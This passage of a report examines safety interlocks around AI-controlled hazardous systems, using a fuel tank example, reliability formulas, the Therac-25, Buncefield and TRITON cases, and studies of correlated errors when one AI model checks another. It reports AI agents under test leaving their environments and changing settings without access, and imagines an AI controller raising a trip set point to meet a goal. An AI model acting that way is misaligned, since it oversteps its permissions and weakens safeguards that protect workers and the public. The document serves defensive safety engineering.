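# Verifying safety interlocks on AI-controlled hazardous systems, and governing their deployment

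## What a safety interlock is, and what changes when AI is the controller

A safety interlock is a device or piece of logic that blocks a hazardous action unless some condition holds, or that forces equipment into a safe state once a measurement crosses a limit. For example, the door switch on a microwave oven prevents it from running while the door is open. Chemical plants, waterworks, railways and weapons have larger versions. Engineers fit interlocks because the person or computer that normally runs the equipment sometimes makes mistakes.

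Companies now give AI systems parts of that routine control. Nobody can yet fully verify a large learned model, which would mean showing in advance that it will behave acceptably in every situation it may encounter. But if an interlock, a simple and separate device, will stop the dangerous outcome whatever commands the AI issues, perhaps nobody needs to verify the AI at all. Safety engineers long ago worked out most of the conditions under which this reasoning holds. They did so for controllers far simpler than a neural network, but their terms are still useful.

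### A tank, a controller and a trip

An AI controller might fill a tank at a fuel depot with petrol from a pipeline. It reads the level gauge, adjusts a control valve to set the flow, and decides when to stop. Higher up the tank is a second level sensor with its own wiring and small logic unit. If petrol reaches that sensor, the logic unit closes the inlet valve, a separate shut-off valve on the supply line, without involving the AI. Engineers call this arrangement a high-level trip.

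British depots have had a strong reason to fit such trips since 11 December 2005, when explosions and fires struck the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire. Earlier guidance had described an independent high-level detector as useful but, except at unattended sites, had relied on a person to respond to it. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007) called for overfill prevention that works automatically and is "physically and electrically separate and independent" from the tank gauge. PSLG, a joint group of regulators and fuel companies, then published detailed guidance in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*. It puts the important levels of a tank in a fixed order and sets the gaps between them according to the time that people or equipment need to respond. The heights below are for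 an imaginary tank with a cross-section of 500 square metres, filling at 600 cubic metres an hour, so the level rises two centimetres a minute.

| Level | Height | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| Normal fill level | 14.2 m | The controller stops filling |
| High alarm | 14.4 m | An alarm sounds; the operator has 15 minutes before the trip acts |
| High-high trip | 14.7 m | The trip closes the inlet valve, with 15 minutes in hand |
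| Overfill level | 15.0 m | Petrol escapes, or the tank suffers damage |

A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to death, injury or serious damage. On this tank, it is petrol at the overfill level with more still coming in. A safe state is a condition in which the hazard cannot cause harm, which here means that the inlet valve is shut and the flow has stopped. A demand is an occasion on which the interlock has to act, in this case whenever the level reaches 14.7 metres. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* describes a demand more bluntly as "an opportunity to act, and thus, to fail".

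A safety function reaches or keeps a safe state for one specified hazard. The limit of one hazard comes from IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, repeats the standard's definitions. In a plant, the equipment that carries out safety functions is called a safety instrumented system and is separate from the ordinary control system. It consists of sensors, logic and actuators (the parts that move something, such as a valve and its motor). HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from the British Health and Safety Executive, also includes the power and compressed air that these parts need. A common design removes some of that dependence by using air pressure to hold the valve open against a spring, so that the valve closes if the air is lost.

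For a fuel tank, stopping the flow is enough, but other processes need continued action to stay safe. HSE's examples are injecting an inhibitor into a reaction and supplying emergency cooling. Safeguards like these fail if their supplies fail.

### Devices that resemble an interlock

Organizations define "interlock" differently. AIChE's glossary entry *Interlock* covers both a protective response to an out-of-limit condition and a switch that prevents equipment from operating while a hazard exists. HSE separates the two. A trip detects that the plant has left its safe limits and brings it back, and should not normally reset itself. An interlock prevents a control action that might start a hazard, and resets itself once the condition clears. The Buncefield board lists "trip systems" and "safety interlock systems" as names for the same thing. The broad sense is more useful here, so the tank's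 high-level trip counts as an interlock. On the same tank, an interlock in HSE's narrow sense would block any command to open the inlet valve while the upper sensor reads high.

An alarm alerts a person, and the flow stops only if that person notices, works out what is wrong and acts. HSE assumes that in a well-designed system an operator will fail to take the right action about one time in ten, and accepts a figure of one in a hundred where the company has taken exceptional care. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* credits a low-integrity alarm with cutting risk by a factor of up to ten, provided the operator responds correctly. The Buncefield board preferred an automatic trip partly because, if the same operators run the filling and answer the last alarm, one distraction can make them fail at both. An AI that fills the tank and handles its alarms would have the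 same weakness.

A person has to start an emergency stop by pressing a button, which then triggers a protective response directly. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) gives the emergency stop and the protective stop as its two examples of safety functions. In machinery practice, a sensor can trigger a protective stop, for instance when somebody steps into a robot's working area. The difference matters with a fast controller, because an emergency stop can't begin until a person reacts.

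An ordinary control limit is a setting inside the control system, such as an instruction to stop filling a tank at 14.2 metres. It keeps the plant within its normal range thousands of times without trouble. But it relies on the same gauge and computer used for filling, so if the gauge sticks at 13 metres, the controller and the limit both fail. PSLG similarly notes that the prompts operators can set on a tank gauge add little to overall integrity, because the same instrument usually drives both the prompts and the high alarm.

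A software guardrail inside a model is even less like an interlock. Developers may train a model to refuse dangerous commands, instruct it never to exceed a level, or filter its output. These measures can make bad commands rarer, and so reduce demands on the trip, but they are part of the controller. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cybersecurity agencies, warn in joint guidance that manipulation of an AI's data, model or deployment software can cause guardrails and functional safety measures to be bypassed. Writing a guardrail as a rule is therefore not enough to credit it as a separate layer of protection.

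Security controls, by contrast, stop unauthorised people or software from changing or disabling a system. Examples include a password on the trip's settings, a locked cabinet, and a firewall around the plant's operational technology (the computers and networks that monitor and move physical equipment). These controls don't close valves, so an authorised AI controller can still overfill a tank, and only the trip will stop it. But the trip gives little protection if anyone on the network can change its settings, so the interlock needs security controls around it.

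### Verification and validation

Verification means checking whether a device meets its specification. Suppose the specification for the trip requires the inlet valve to close within one minute of the upper sensor detecting petrol at 14.7 metres. A technician can raise the level under supervision, time the valve and compare the result with the specification.

Validation checks whether meeting the specification removes the hazard. The trip may pass every test and still fail to prevent an overflow. For example, if a transfer line from a neighbouring tank joins downstream of the inlet valve, petrol keeps arriving after the valve closes as specified. A specification can also create a new hazard. PSLG notes that some transfers have to end gradually, because a valve that shuts too fast can send a damaging pressure surge back up the pipeline. A specification that required closure in two seconds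 might prevent an overflow but burst a pipe.

The trip's specification fits in one sentence, but a learned controller often has no comparable specification. According to *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the British Institution of Engineering and Technology, AI development tends to rely on the quality and completeness of data, whereas conventional development works down from requirements. The resulting algorithm inherits the imperfections of those data. Verifiers then have no complete specification to check the controller against, which makes it attractive to move the burden of proof from the controller to the trip.

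### How reliable the interlock has to be

IEC 61508 grades safety functions into four safety integrity levels, or SILs, of which SIL 4 is the strictest. It uses different measures for safeguards that act rarely and for those that act often or all the time.

A low-demand safety function has to act no more than about once a year. It is measured by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that the interlock does not act when it has to. *Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems* (Brown, 2000) explains how to set the target. The engineer estimates how often the hazardous event would occur without the safeguard, decides how often is tolerable, and divides the first frequency by the second. If an unprotected tank would overflow once in 10 years and the tolerable frequency is once in 5,000 years, the safeguard has to cut the risk by a factor of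 500, so it may fail on no more than one demand in 500, which is within the SIL 2 range.

A safeguard that operates continuously has no separate occasions on which to count failures. Brown's example is a control loop that must keep a temperature below an upper limit at all times. If it fails, there may be nothing else to prevent an accident. The measure is therefore the rate of dangerous failures per hour. The standard also applies this measure to safeguards that act on demand more than once a year.

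| Level | Low demand: probability of failure on demand | Low demand: risk reduction | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

These bands are less demanding than outsiders might expect. PSLG sets SIL 1 as the minimum for a petrol tank's overfill prevention, and SIL 1 permits a trip that fails on nearly one demand in ten. The Buncefield board found that most safety instrumented systems in the British chemical and petrochemical industries were specified at SIL 1 or SIL 2, because companies prefer not to rely on such systems alone where the hazard is great. A SIL also applies to a whole safety function, so a sensor certified to SIL 3 is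 of little use if the valve sticks.

### What an AI controller changes

Conventional safety practice has never depended on a trustworthy controller. Under IEC 61508, a plant cannot claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour for its ordinary control system unless it builds that system to the standard's safety requirements. That limit is about one dangerous failure every eleven years. HSE treats such failures as part of the sequence that starts an accident, and does not count the controller as a safeguard against it. On paper, an AI controller can take the same place in the calculation.

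The failure rate of an AI controller is hard to justify. HSE expects a controller's failure rate to be supported by experience with the system in a similar application, a reliability analysis or industry data. A newly trained model may have no comparable record, and HSE says to treat a learning system in direct control of a process as "novel". Retraining adds to the problem because, as ISO/IEC observe, continued learning moves the system's behaviour away from what engineers have tested.

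The missing number also affects the trip. Suppose a trip fails on one demand in a hundred, independently of the controller. If a conventional controller causes a demand once in eleven years, the tank overflows about once in 1,100 years. If an AI drives the level up to the trip every year, the tank overflows about once in a hundred years, even though the trip and its condition are the same. If demands come more than once a year, the low-demand column of the table no longer applies and the depot has to justify the trip again. So even an operator who chooses not to verify the AI needs to know, or to limit, how often it will place a demand on the trip.

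An AI controller may also err in less familiar ways. A conventional controller tends to fail through a stuck output, a broken sensor or a programming mistake, and hazard analysts have long lists of these. A learned controller can issue commands that are normal individually but dangerous in combination. If it is an agent with access to other software, its actions may affect much more than the control valve.

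How much of this applies today depends on the level of the plant. CISA and ASD's ACSC use the Purdue Model, which sorts a company's equipment into levels from the valve to the head office. Sensors and actuators at level 0 mostly supply data for training models. Some local controllers at level 1 already run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a known safe state. At level 2, where operators supervise a single process, models check for early signs of equipment trouble. Site-wide systems at level 3 use models to predict maintenance needs and advise operators. Large language models typically work on the business networks at levels 4 and 5, often with data exported from the plant.

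The AI on the imaginary tank has more authority than the typical model in that survey because it moves a valve itself. The agencies advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, partly because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. They also say that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions.

### Three ways to combine AI with a safety function

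ISO/IEC distinguish three arrangements, and arguments about "AI in safety systems" often go wrong by mixing them up.

AI can be part of the safety function. On the tank, a camera and a neural network might judge the petrol level and close the inlet valve. Verifying the trip then requires verifying a learned model, and engineers disagree over whether any evidence could be enough. ISO/IEC note that mature functional safety standards do not cover this use and that some explicitly forbid it.

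A safety function that contains no AI can also protect equipment that an AI controls, as the high-level trip does on the tank. Egawa and Mariani describe two versions. In one, a detector switches control from the AI to a simpler backup, which might just stop the equipment. In the other, a supervisor restricts the AI to actions already known to be safe.

Finally, engineers can use AI while designing the safety function. An engineer might ask a language model to list the ways a tank can overflow, or to write the trip's logic. The finished device contains no AI and can behave as simply as any other trip. But if the model left the transfer line out of its list, the specification omits it too, and testing the device against the specification will not reveal the omission.

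A single depot could use all three at once. If the same family of models had also drafted the trip's requirements, the depot's claim to have a conventional trip around its AI would be true but incomplete.

### The independent-safeguard argument

The argument for running the tank without verifying its controller applies when a conventional safety function surrounds the AI. The argument has six premises.

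1. The safeguard fails independently of the AI. Whatever leads the AI to overfill the tank, be it a bad gauge, a power fault or a mistake in design, does not also disable the trip.
2. Nobody, the AI included, can alter or bypass the safeguard without authority. The set point stays at 14.7 metres, and no one quietly switches the trip off to finish a delivery.
3. The safeguard's logic captures the hazard, and the device works. Closing this valve at this level really does prevent an overflow, and the sensor, logic and valve perform as the specification requires.
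4. The safeguard can act in time to reach a safe state. At the fastest flow the AI can produce, the valve shuts before the petrol reaches 15 metres.
5. The evidence supports the reliability claimed. If the depot claims SIL 2, it has grounds for believing that the trip will fail on fewer than one demand in a hundred.
6. Someone able to stop operation checks that all this stays true, through repairs, software updates, changes of staff and pressure to keep the fuel moving.

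The conclusion drawn from these is that the depot can accept the risk of an overflow without verifying the AI. This applies only to overflow, because a safety function addresses one specified hazard. The AI could still pump petrol into a half-empty diesel tank without triggering the level trip. To address that hazard, the depot needs a different safeguard or some evidence about the AI itself.

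## Independence: how the safeguard and the controller can fail together

The independent-safeguard argument first requires that whatever leads the AI to overfill the tank does not also disable the trip. Two devices fail independently when learning that one has failed doesn't change the odds that the other has. An engineer can multiply the demand rate by the trip's probability of failure on demand to get the overflow rate only if the failures are independent. A common cause failure is one event or mistake that disables several safeguards, or a safeguard and the controller, together. If such failures can occur, the calculated overflow rate is too low.

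A depot can lose independence in at least six places.

| What they might share | Independence on the tank | How the depot loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The trip has its own level sensor | The AI's gauge also feeds the trip, and sticks at 13 m |
| Logic | The trip has its own logic unit | The trip runs as a program on the AI's computer, which crashes |
| Power | The inlet valve closes by itself if power or air fails | The valve needs power to close, and a power cut is what upset the controller |
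| Actuators | The trip closes a separate shut-off valve | The trip closes the AI's control valve, which debris has jammed open |
| Design assumptions | Different people work out the filling plan and the trip setting | One wrong figure for the tank's height goes into both |
| Maintenance | Different people service the gauge and the trip | One technician sets both sensors to read 40 cm low, so the trip acts at 15.1 m |

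An inspector can find the first four on a drawing or by following the cables, but not shared assumptions or shared maintenance. Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues (2024), in *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems*, explain the difference using terms from the safety standards. Random hardware faults come from components that break. Systematic faults come from weaknesses in the design, and conditions such as electromagnetic interference can trigger them. A duplicate channel protects against a broken component, but a systematic fault will probably affect both channels if they are identical. The usual remedy is diversity, which means giving the channels different circuits, software concepts and developers.

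### What a second channel is worth

A trip that has seized up gives no sign of it until somebody tests it or the petrol arrives. Let λ be the rate of these dangerous undetected failures and T the time between tests. If the trip works just after a test, the chance that it has failed t hours later is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very nearly λt while λt is small. That chance climbs in a straight line from zero to λT, so the average probability of failure on demand is half the final value:

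PFD ≈ λT/2

With λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour and a test once a year (every 8,760 hours), this comes to 4.4 × 10⁻³, or one failure in about 230 demands, which is within the SIL 2 band.

Suppose the depot installs a second channel with its own sensor, logic and valve, so that either channel alone can stop the flow. If the two fail independently, the chance that both have failed after t hours is (λt)², and the average over the year is (λT)²/3, or 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. (Squaring the single-channel average, λT/2, would give a divisor of 4. The true figure is a little higher because the two channels' failure probabilities rise together and peak just before their shared test.) By this calculation, the second channel moves the depot from SIL 2 to SIL 4.

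But some failures will hit both channels at once. Call that fraction β. Each channel then fails on its own at the rate (1 − β)λ, and the pair fails together at the rate βλ:

PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

With β at 5%, independent failures contribute 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ and common cause failures contribute 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. The total is 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, more than nine times the figure for independent channels, and about 90% of it is common cause. A third identical channel would reduce the total only to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, while halving β would reduce it to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, so the money is better spent on making the two channels different than on adding a third.

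The formula covers only failures that start between tests, so λ doesn't include a tank height that was wrong from the first day.

### The same trip with a busier controller

With the single channel, if a conventional controller pushes the level up to the trip point once every ten years, the tank overflows about once every 2,300 years.

An AI told to maximise the depot's storage may plan to stop filling at 14.6 metres instead of 14.2. This fits more petrol into each tank and causes no problem on most days, but a small gauge error or a surge in the pipeline is now enough for the petrol to reach 14.7 metres. If that happens once a year, the tank overflows about once in 230 years, ten times as often as before, even though the trip's certificate is still accurate. To restore the old rate, the depot would have to test the trip about every five weeks or add the second channel.

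The multiplication is also wrong if some demands have a cause that disables the trip too. If c is the share of such demands, the overflow rate is the demand rate × [c + (1 − c) × PFD]. With one demand a year and c at 1%, the tank overflows about once in 70 years, and shared causes account for more of these overflows than the trip's random failures do.

### Therac-25: the controller guards itself

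The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by the Canadian company AECL. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) uses lawsuits and regulators' files to reconstruct six massive overdoses that occurred between June 1985 and January 1987.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray mode needed about a hundred times the beam current because a filter in the beam's path absorbed so much of it. A turntable moved the filter into place. If the machine fired at X-ray current with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received a far stronger beam than intended. On an earlier model, the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks guarded against this. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and relied on software for much of this protection. That software ran on the same computer that set up and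 fired the beam. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and gave the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy as 10⁻¹¹, without justification.

In March 1986, a radiotherapy machine operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electrons, then quickly corrected it. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, but the program checked for edits only while setting the first one, so it missed her correction. The turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. The console showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units out of the 202 she had requested. She pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. The prescribed dose was 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that the patient received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second. He died five months later. Three weeks after his accident,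 the same sequence of keystrokes led to a fatal injury to another patient at the clinic.

The older Therac-20 contained the same bug. At the University of Chicago, the machine's fuses and breakers tripped up to three times a week whenever a new class of students began using it, then not again for months. A physicist there found that the students' unusual ways of editing the screen set off the same error as at Tyler. The error was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because separate protective circuits kept the beam off every time, but it killed people on the Therac-25, which lacked those interlocks.

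Canadian regulators asked AECL for an independent check on the turntable in November 1985, but AECL had not fitted one by the time of the first Tyler accident four months later. Its later corrections included a hardware circuit that, according to Leveson and Turner, detects an unsafe level of radiation and halts the beam after a single pulse, whatever the software is doing. But in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written thirty years later, Leveson observed that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

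A separate interlock would not have fixed everything that was wrong at AECL. Leveson and Turner note that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements, such as a condition that nobody thought of, rather than from coding errors. A hardware interlock built to the same mistaken requirements would have the same gap.

### Buncefield: separate devices, shared neglect

Tank 912 at Buncefield had a separate safeguard, but it didn't work. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011), which the Health and Safety Executive and the Environment Agency issued after the criminal trials, explains why.

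Petrol had been flowing into the tank since 18:50 on Saturday. At 03:05 on Sunday the automatic gauge froze while the level kept rising. The control room had three high-level alarms for the tank, and all three took their reading from that gauge, so none of them sounded. An independent switch above them should have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines, but it did not work either. Petrol began to spill from the roof vents at 05:37. By the time the vapour exploded, soon after 06:00, more than 250,000 litres had escaped. The explosion injured over 40 people, and the fire burned for five days.

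The switch had a test lever that simulated a full tank when raised. A padlock was meant to hold the lever level in normal service, because the switch would not work if the lever dropped below that position. The manufacturer had not made this clear, and the contractor that installed the switch, Motherwell Control Systems, seems to have thought the padlock was there to deter tampering, so nobody fitted it. Technicians tested the switch periodically and then left the lever either in the disabled position or free to fall into it. The λT/2 formula assumes that the device works after each test, but at Buncefield testing could leave the switch disabled.

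The gauge and the switch had their own sensors and failed for unrelated mechanical reasons, but the same people were responsible for both. Motherwell had installed the switch and also maintained the gauge. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, roughly once a week, and neither Motherwell nor the site's managers established why. Supervisors often freed it themselves and didn't always log the fault. The gauge was unreliable and the switch was often out of action, and each device's weakness made the depot depend more on the other.

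Demands on the safeguard were also more likely than a simple estimate would have assumed. The site's throughput had grown fourfold since the late 1960s, and space was short. Supervisors used the alarms to decide when to stop filling, and sometimes let the level pass the "high" alarm or even the "high-high" alarm. An AI trained on this depot's records to fill tanks would have learned the same practice.

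### Programs written separately

Diversity is supposed to deal with systematic faults. If separate teams write the controller's software and the trip's, perhaps they won't make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested a strong form of this idea in the mid-1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, and told them not to discuss it with each other. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment, and then all 27 ran on the same million cases. Of the 27 programs, 23 got more than 99.9% of the cases right, including six that never failed. But on 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed together.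 The statistic they report implies that there would have been only about 126 such cases if the programs had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed.

The common faults turned up at both universities. Several programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases. More than one checked whether three points lie on a line but forgot one of the two ways they can. Some parts of a problem seem to be hard for everybody. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce such faults. The original experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson said that writing several versions may still be worthwhile. They objected to calculating the benefit as if the versions failed independently.

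AI has made it very easy to produce extra versions of a program. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment using the original specification but with AI coding agents in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many made the same mistake, using the circle that passes through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle that encloses them.

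Voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 to 131. That drop overstates the benefit, because one bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures and the other two in its group could always outvote it. The share with no failures rose less sharply, from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups of three. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how far voting falls short of what independence would give, using 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among three or five programs delivered a little over 40% of the improvement expected under independence, and less than 30% when all the programs came from the same model.

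So at the depot, having one AI write the controller's code and another write the trip's logic provides some diversity, but it doesn't justify multiplying their failure rates.

### One AI checking another

A depot might also have a second model review each command before it reaches the valve. The danger is that both accept the same bad command. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call the equivalent event in their experiments, where two models accept the same false claim, a false agreement. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

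rate of false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For two checkers with the same small error rate p, the chance that both miss a bad command is roughly p² + ρp. This is the formula for the two-channel trip with ρ in place of β, but ρ is much larger than β. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families, using classifiers that read the models' internal activity. If each checker lets through one bad command in a hundred, independent checkers would both miss one in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.26, they would both miss about one in 370. These figures are only illustrative, because the models in the study were wrong far more often than one time in a hundred, and nobody knows whether the correlation is the same for rare errors in plant control.

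Buying the second model from another company seems to help little. In the same experiments, pairing models from different families changed the rate of false agreement from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of classifier, and from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them, so better models may not remove the problem.

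Adding more models to a panel soon stops helping much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so by a standard formula the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes (9/(1 + 8 × 0.39)). With that correlation, a panel of any size is worth fewer than three. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, although at least one of the fifteen was right 98% of the time. Models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

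Pairwise correlation can understate the risk that all models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compares 67 models and treats the share of questions that every model gets wrong as the limit on voting, because choosing among wrong answers cannot produce a right one. In open-ended mathematics and code, that share was 2.5 to 8.3 times what the pairwise correlations implied. On some multiple-choice tests, the share was close to zero.

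These benchmarks test language and reasoning rather than control of petrol tanks, so a plant would need its own measurements, but they do suggest what to credit. A second model can catch many of the controller's slips, such as a flow rate in the wrong units, and so reduce demands on the trip. But if it reads the same stuck gauge, it will approve the same bad command, however different its training was. A float switch at 14.7 metres has no training data, so it cannot share errors that come from the controller's training. Klüver and colleagues raise the possibility of adding an AI channel to a conventional one for diversity. That is more promising than using two AIs, as long as the conventional channel can reach the safe state alone.

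### The operator as a layer

The operator in the control room is the last candidate for an independent layer. HSE usually credits an operator who answers an alarm with stopping nine in ten events. With that credit, if the AI drives the tank's level up to the alarm once a year, the trip would face one demand in ten years, and the overflow rate would return to about once in 2,300 years.

The operator needs time to earn that credit. The 15 minutes between the tank's high alarm and the trip assume a flow of 600 cubic metres an hour. At 900, the operator has only 10 minutes. Shortly before the Buncefield explosion, the flow in the pipeline feeding the tank rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour, and nobody told the supervisors. They also couldn't simply shut that pipeline from their desks, because no one had ever connected the emergency stop button on the screen. One of their few real options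 was to telephone another terminal.

The operator also needs information that does not depend on whatever has failed. Suppose half of the AI's overfills begin with a false level reading, and the operator can see the tank level only on the AI's display. The operator misses all of those overfills and a tenth of the rest, 55% in total, so the risk reduction credited to the operator drops from a factor of ten to less than two. If every overfill begins with a false reading, even an attentive operator earns no credit, because the display shows the same false reading that misled the AI.

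Operators in both accidents were in that position. At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the Therac-25 displayed "no dose" after each attempt, so the operator pressed proceed again and again, and the patient received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads. On the day of the first accident in Tyler, the video link to the treatment room was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so the console was the operator's only source of information. Operators had also learned to carry on because false alarms were frequent. A therapist at another clinic reported 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. At Buncefield, the supervisors had a single screen for the gauge data, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack. They had no separate reading of the flow in that pipeline.

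AI can weaken this layer further. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that operators who rely on AI may miss whatever it misses, and may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. They recommend training staff to check its output against other evidence, such as temperature and vibration sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. For the tank, a separately wired level display and a flow meter would be enough for a simple check. If petrol is flowing in and the level stays flat, something is wrong. Buncefield's supervisors had improvised a cruder check, sometimes setting a small alarm clock in the control room to remind them that a tank was nearly full. The clock measured only time, but unlike the three alarms on their screen, it did not depend on the gauge.

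## Bypass and tampering: keeping the safeguard as it was approved

The second premise of the independent-safeguard argument is that nobody, including the AI, can alter or bypass the safeguard without authorization. Even a trip with its own sensor, logic and valve gives no protection while it is off. At Buncefield, technicians accidentally disabled the switch because they misunderstood its lever. People and software also disable safeguards deliberately, for reasons ranging from routine repair to sabotage.

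### Four ways to lose a working trip

Technicians sometimes have to bypass a trip to test or repair it without stopping the plant. While the bypass lasts, the trip will miss every demand. If B is the number of hours on bypass in a year, the average probability of failure on demand becomes roughly

PFD ≈ λT/2 + B/8,760

For the tank's single-channel trip, λT/2 was 4.4 × 10⁻³. An eight-hour bypass adds 0.9 × 10⁻³, which hardly matters. A bypass that a technician forgets to remove for a week adds 19 × 10⁻³ and takes the trip from SIL 2 down to SIL 1. The depot can bypass the trip for about 49 hours a year before the trip leaves the SIL 2 band. An approval procedure should therefore require an end time as well as a signature, and substitute protection while the bypass is in place. The simplest substitute is to stop filling the tank, because this removes the demand on its trip.

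Staff may also habitually bypass a safeguard that keeps interrupting them. The formula understates the harm in this case, because it holds only if demands are no more likely during a bypass than at other times. Suppose supervisors switch off the trip for only 1% of the year, but always to fit in the last of a delivery, and half of the year's demands fall in those hours. The trip then misses half of its demands, instead of the one in a hundred or so that the formula gives.

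An intruder has no authority at all, and may want to cause an accident or only to stop the plant and demand money.

An AI controller can weaken the trip without breaking in if the depot has given it permission to change the trip's settings. Suppose managers tell it to reduce interrupted deliveries. The AI finds that the trip sometimes acts on a ripple in the petrol's surface, and raises the set point from 14.7 to 14.9 metres. Fewer deliveries are interrupted, but the time between the trip and an overflow falls from 15 minutes to five. This doesn't look like an attack, because a legitimate account made a valid change. The permission can also be indirect. An AI that schedules maintenance may be able to open a bypass, and one that manages engineering files may be able to edit the approved copy of the trip's program.

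In 2026, AI agents under test left their test environments and changed settings on computers they had not been given access to. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes one that broke into another company's working network. An instruction not to change the trip is only a guardrail inside the controller. The depot is better protected by denying the AI's account permission to change the set point, then testing that restriction by logging in with the account and trying to change it.

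### Why failure rates say nothing about an intruder

In a promotional clip played on Jack Rhysider's podcast *Darknet Diaries*, Schneider Electric says its Triconex safety controllers have run for more than 600 million hours without a failure on demand. If that figure is accurate, their rate of dangerous failures is below about 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95% confidence (three divided by the hours of failure-free service). This record measures how often parts and programs fail by themselves. It doesn't show what happens when somebody tries to rewrite the controller's program, which nobody is publicly known to have attempted before 2017.

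Redundancy doesn't help much either. A Triconex controller has three processors running the same logic, as the industrial security company Dragos explains in *TRISIS Malware* (2017). The processors vote on every output, and the controller takes one out of service if its output differs from the other two. This catches a flipped bit in one processor, but if an intruder replaces the program, all three run the replacement and their outputs still match, so the β in the two-channel formula is 100% for this kind of event.

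An intruder can also disable the trip and then overfill the tank, so that the trip fails when it is needed and its usual reliability no longer matters. If such an attack has a one-in-a-hundred chance of succeeding in any year, it adds about one overflow a century, whether the trip meets SIL 1 or SIL 4. Tables of failure rates don't include that chance, because it depends on who wants to attack the depot and how much effort an attack takes. Either can change within a month, even if the hardware stays the same.

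### TRITON: an attack on the safety system itself

In August 2017 intruders used malware called TRITON against a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. It was the first publicly reported malware to target a safety instrumented system, according to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022), a review from the American research organisation MITRE.

The first sign came in June, when one Triconex controller stopped. Schneider's engineers examined it and found nothing wrong, and the plant restarted. At 7:43 p.m. on Friday 4 August, six controllers failed together. They were meant to shut the plant down if the sulphur recovery unit or the burner management systems became dangerous. Sulphur recovery involves hydrogen sulphide, a gas that can kill almost at once.

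Each controller has a key that blocks changes to its program in the "run" position and allows them over the network in the "program" position. According to Rhysider, who interviewed two of the investigators, the controllers were ten minutes' walk from the control room, so making a change properly meant walking out to turn the key, back to load the program, and out again to lock the controller. Someone had left all six keys in the program position. An alarm reported this every day, and the operators cleared it each time. The safeguards still worked, but the plant's staff had got into the habit of bypassing the lock that prevented changes to them.

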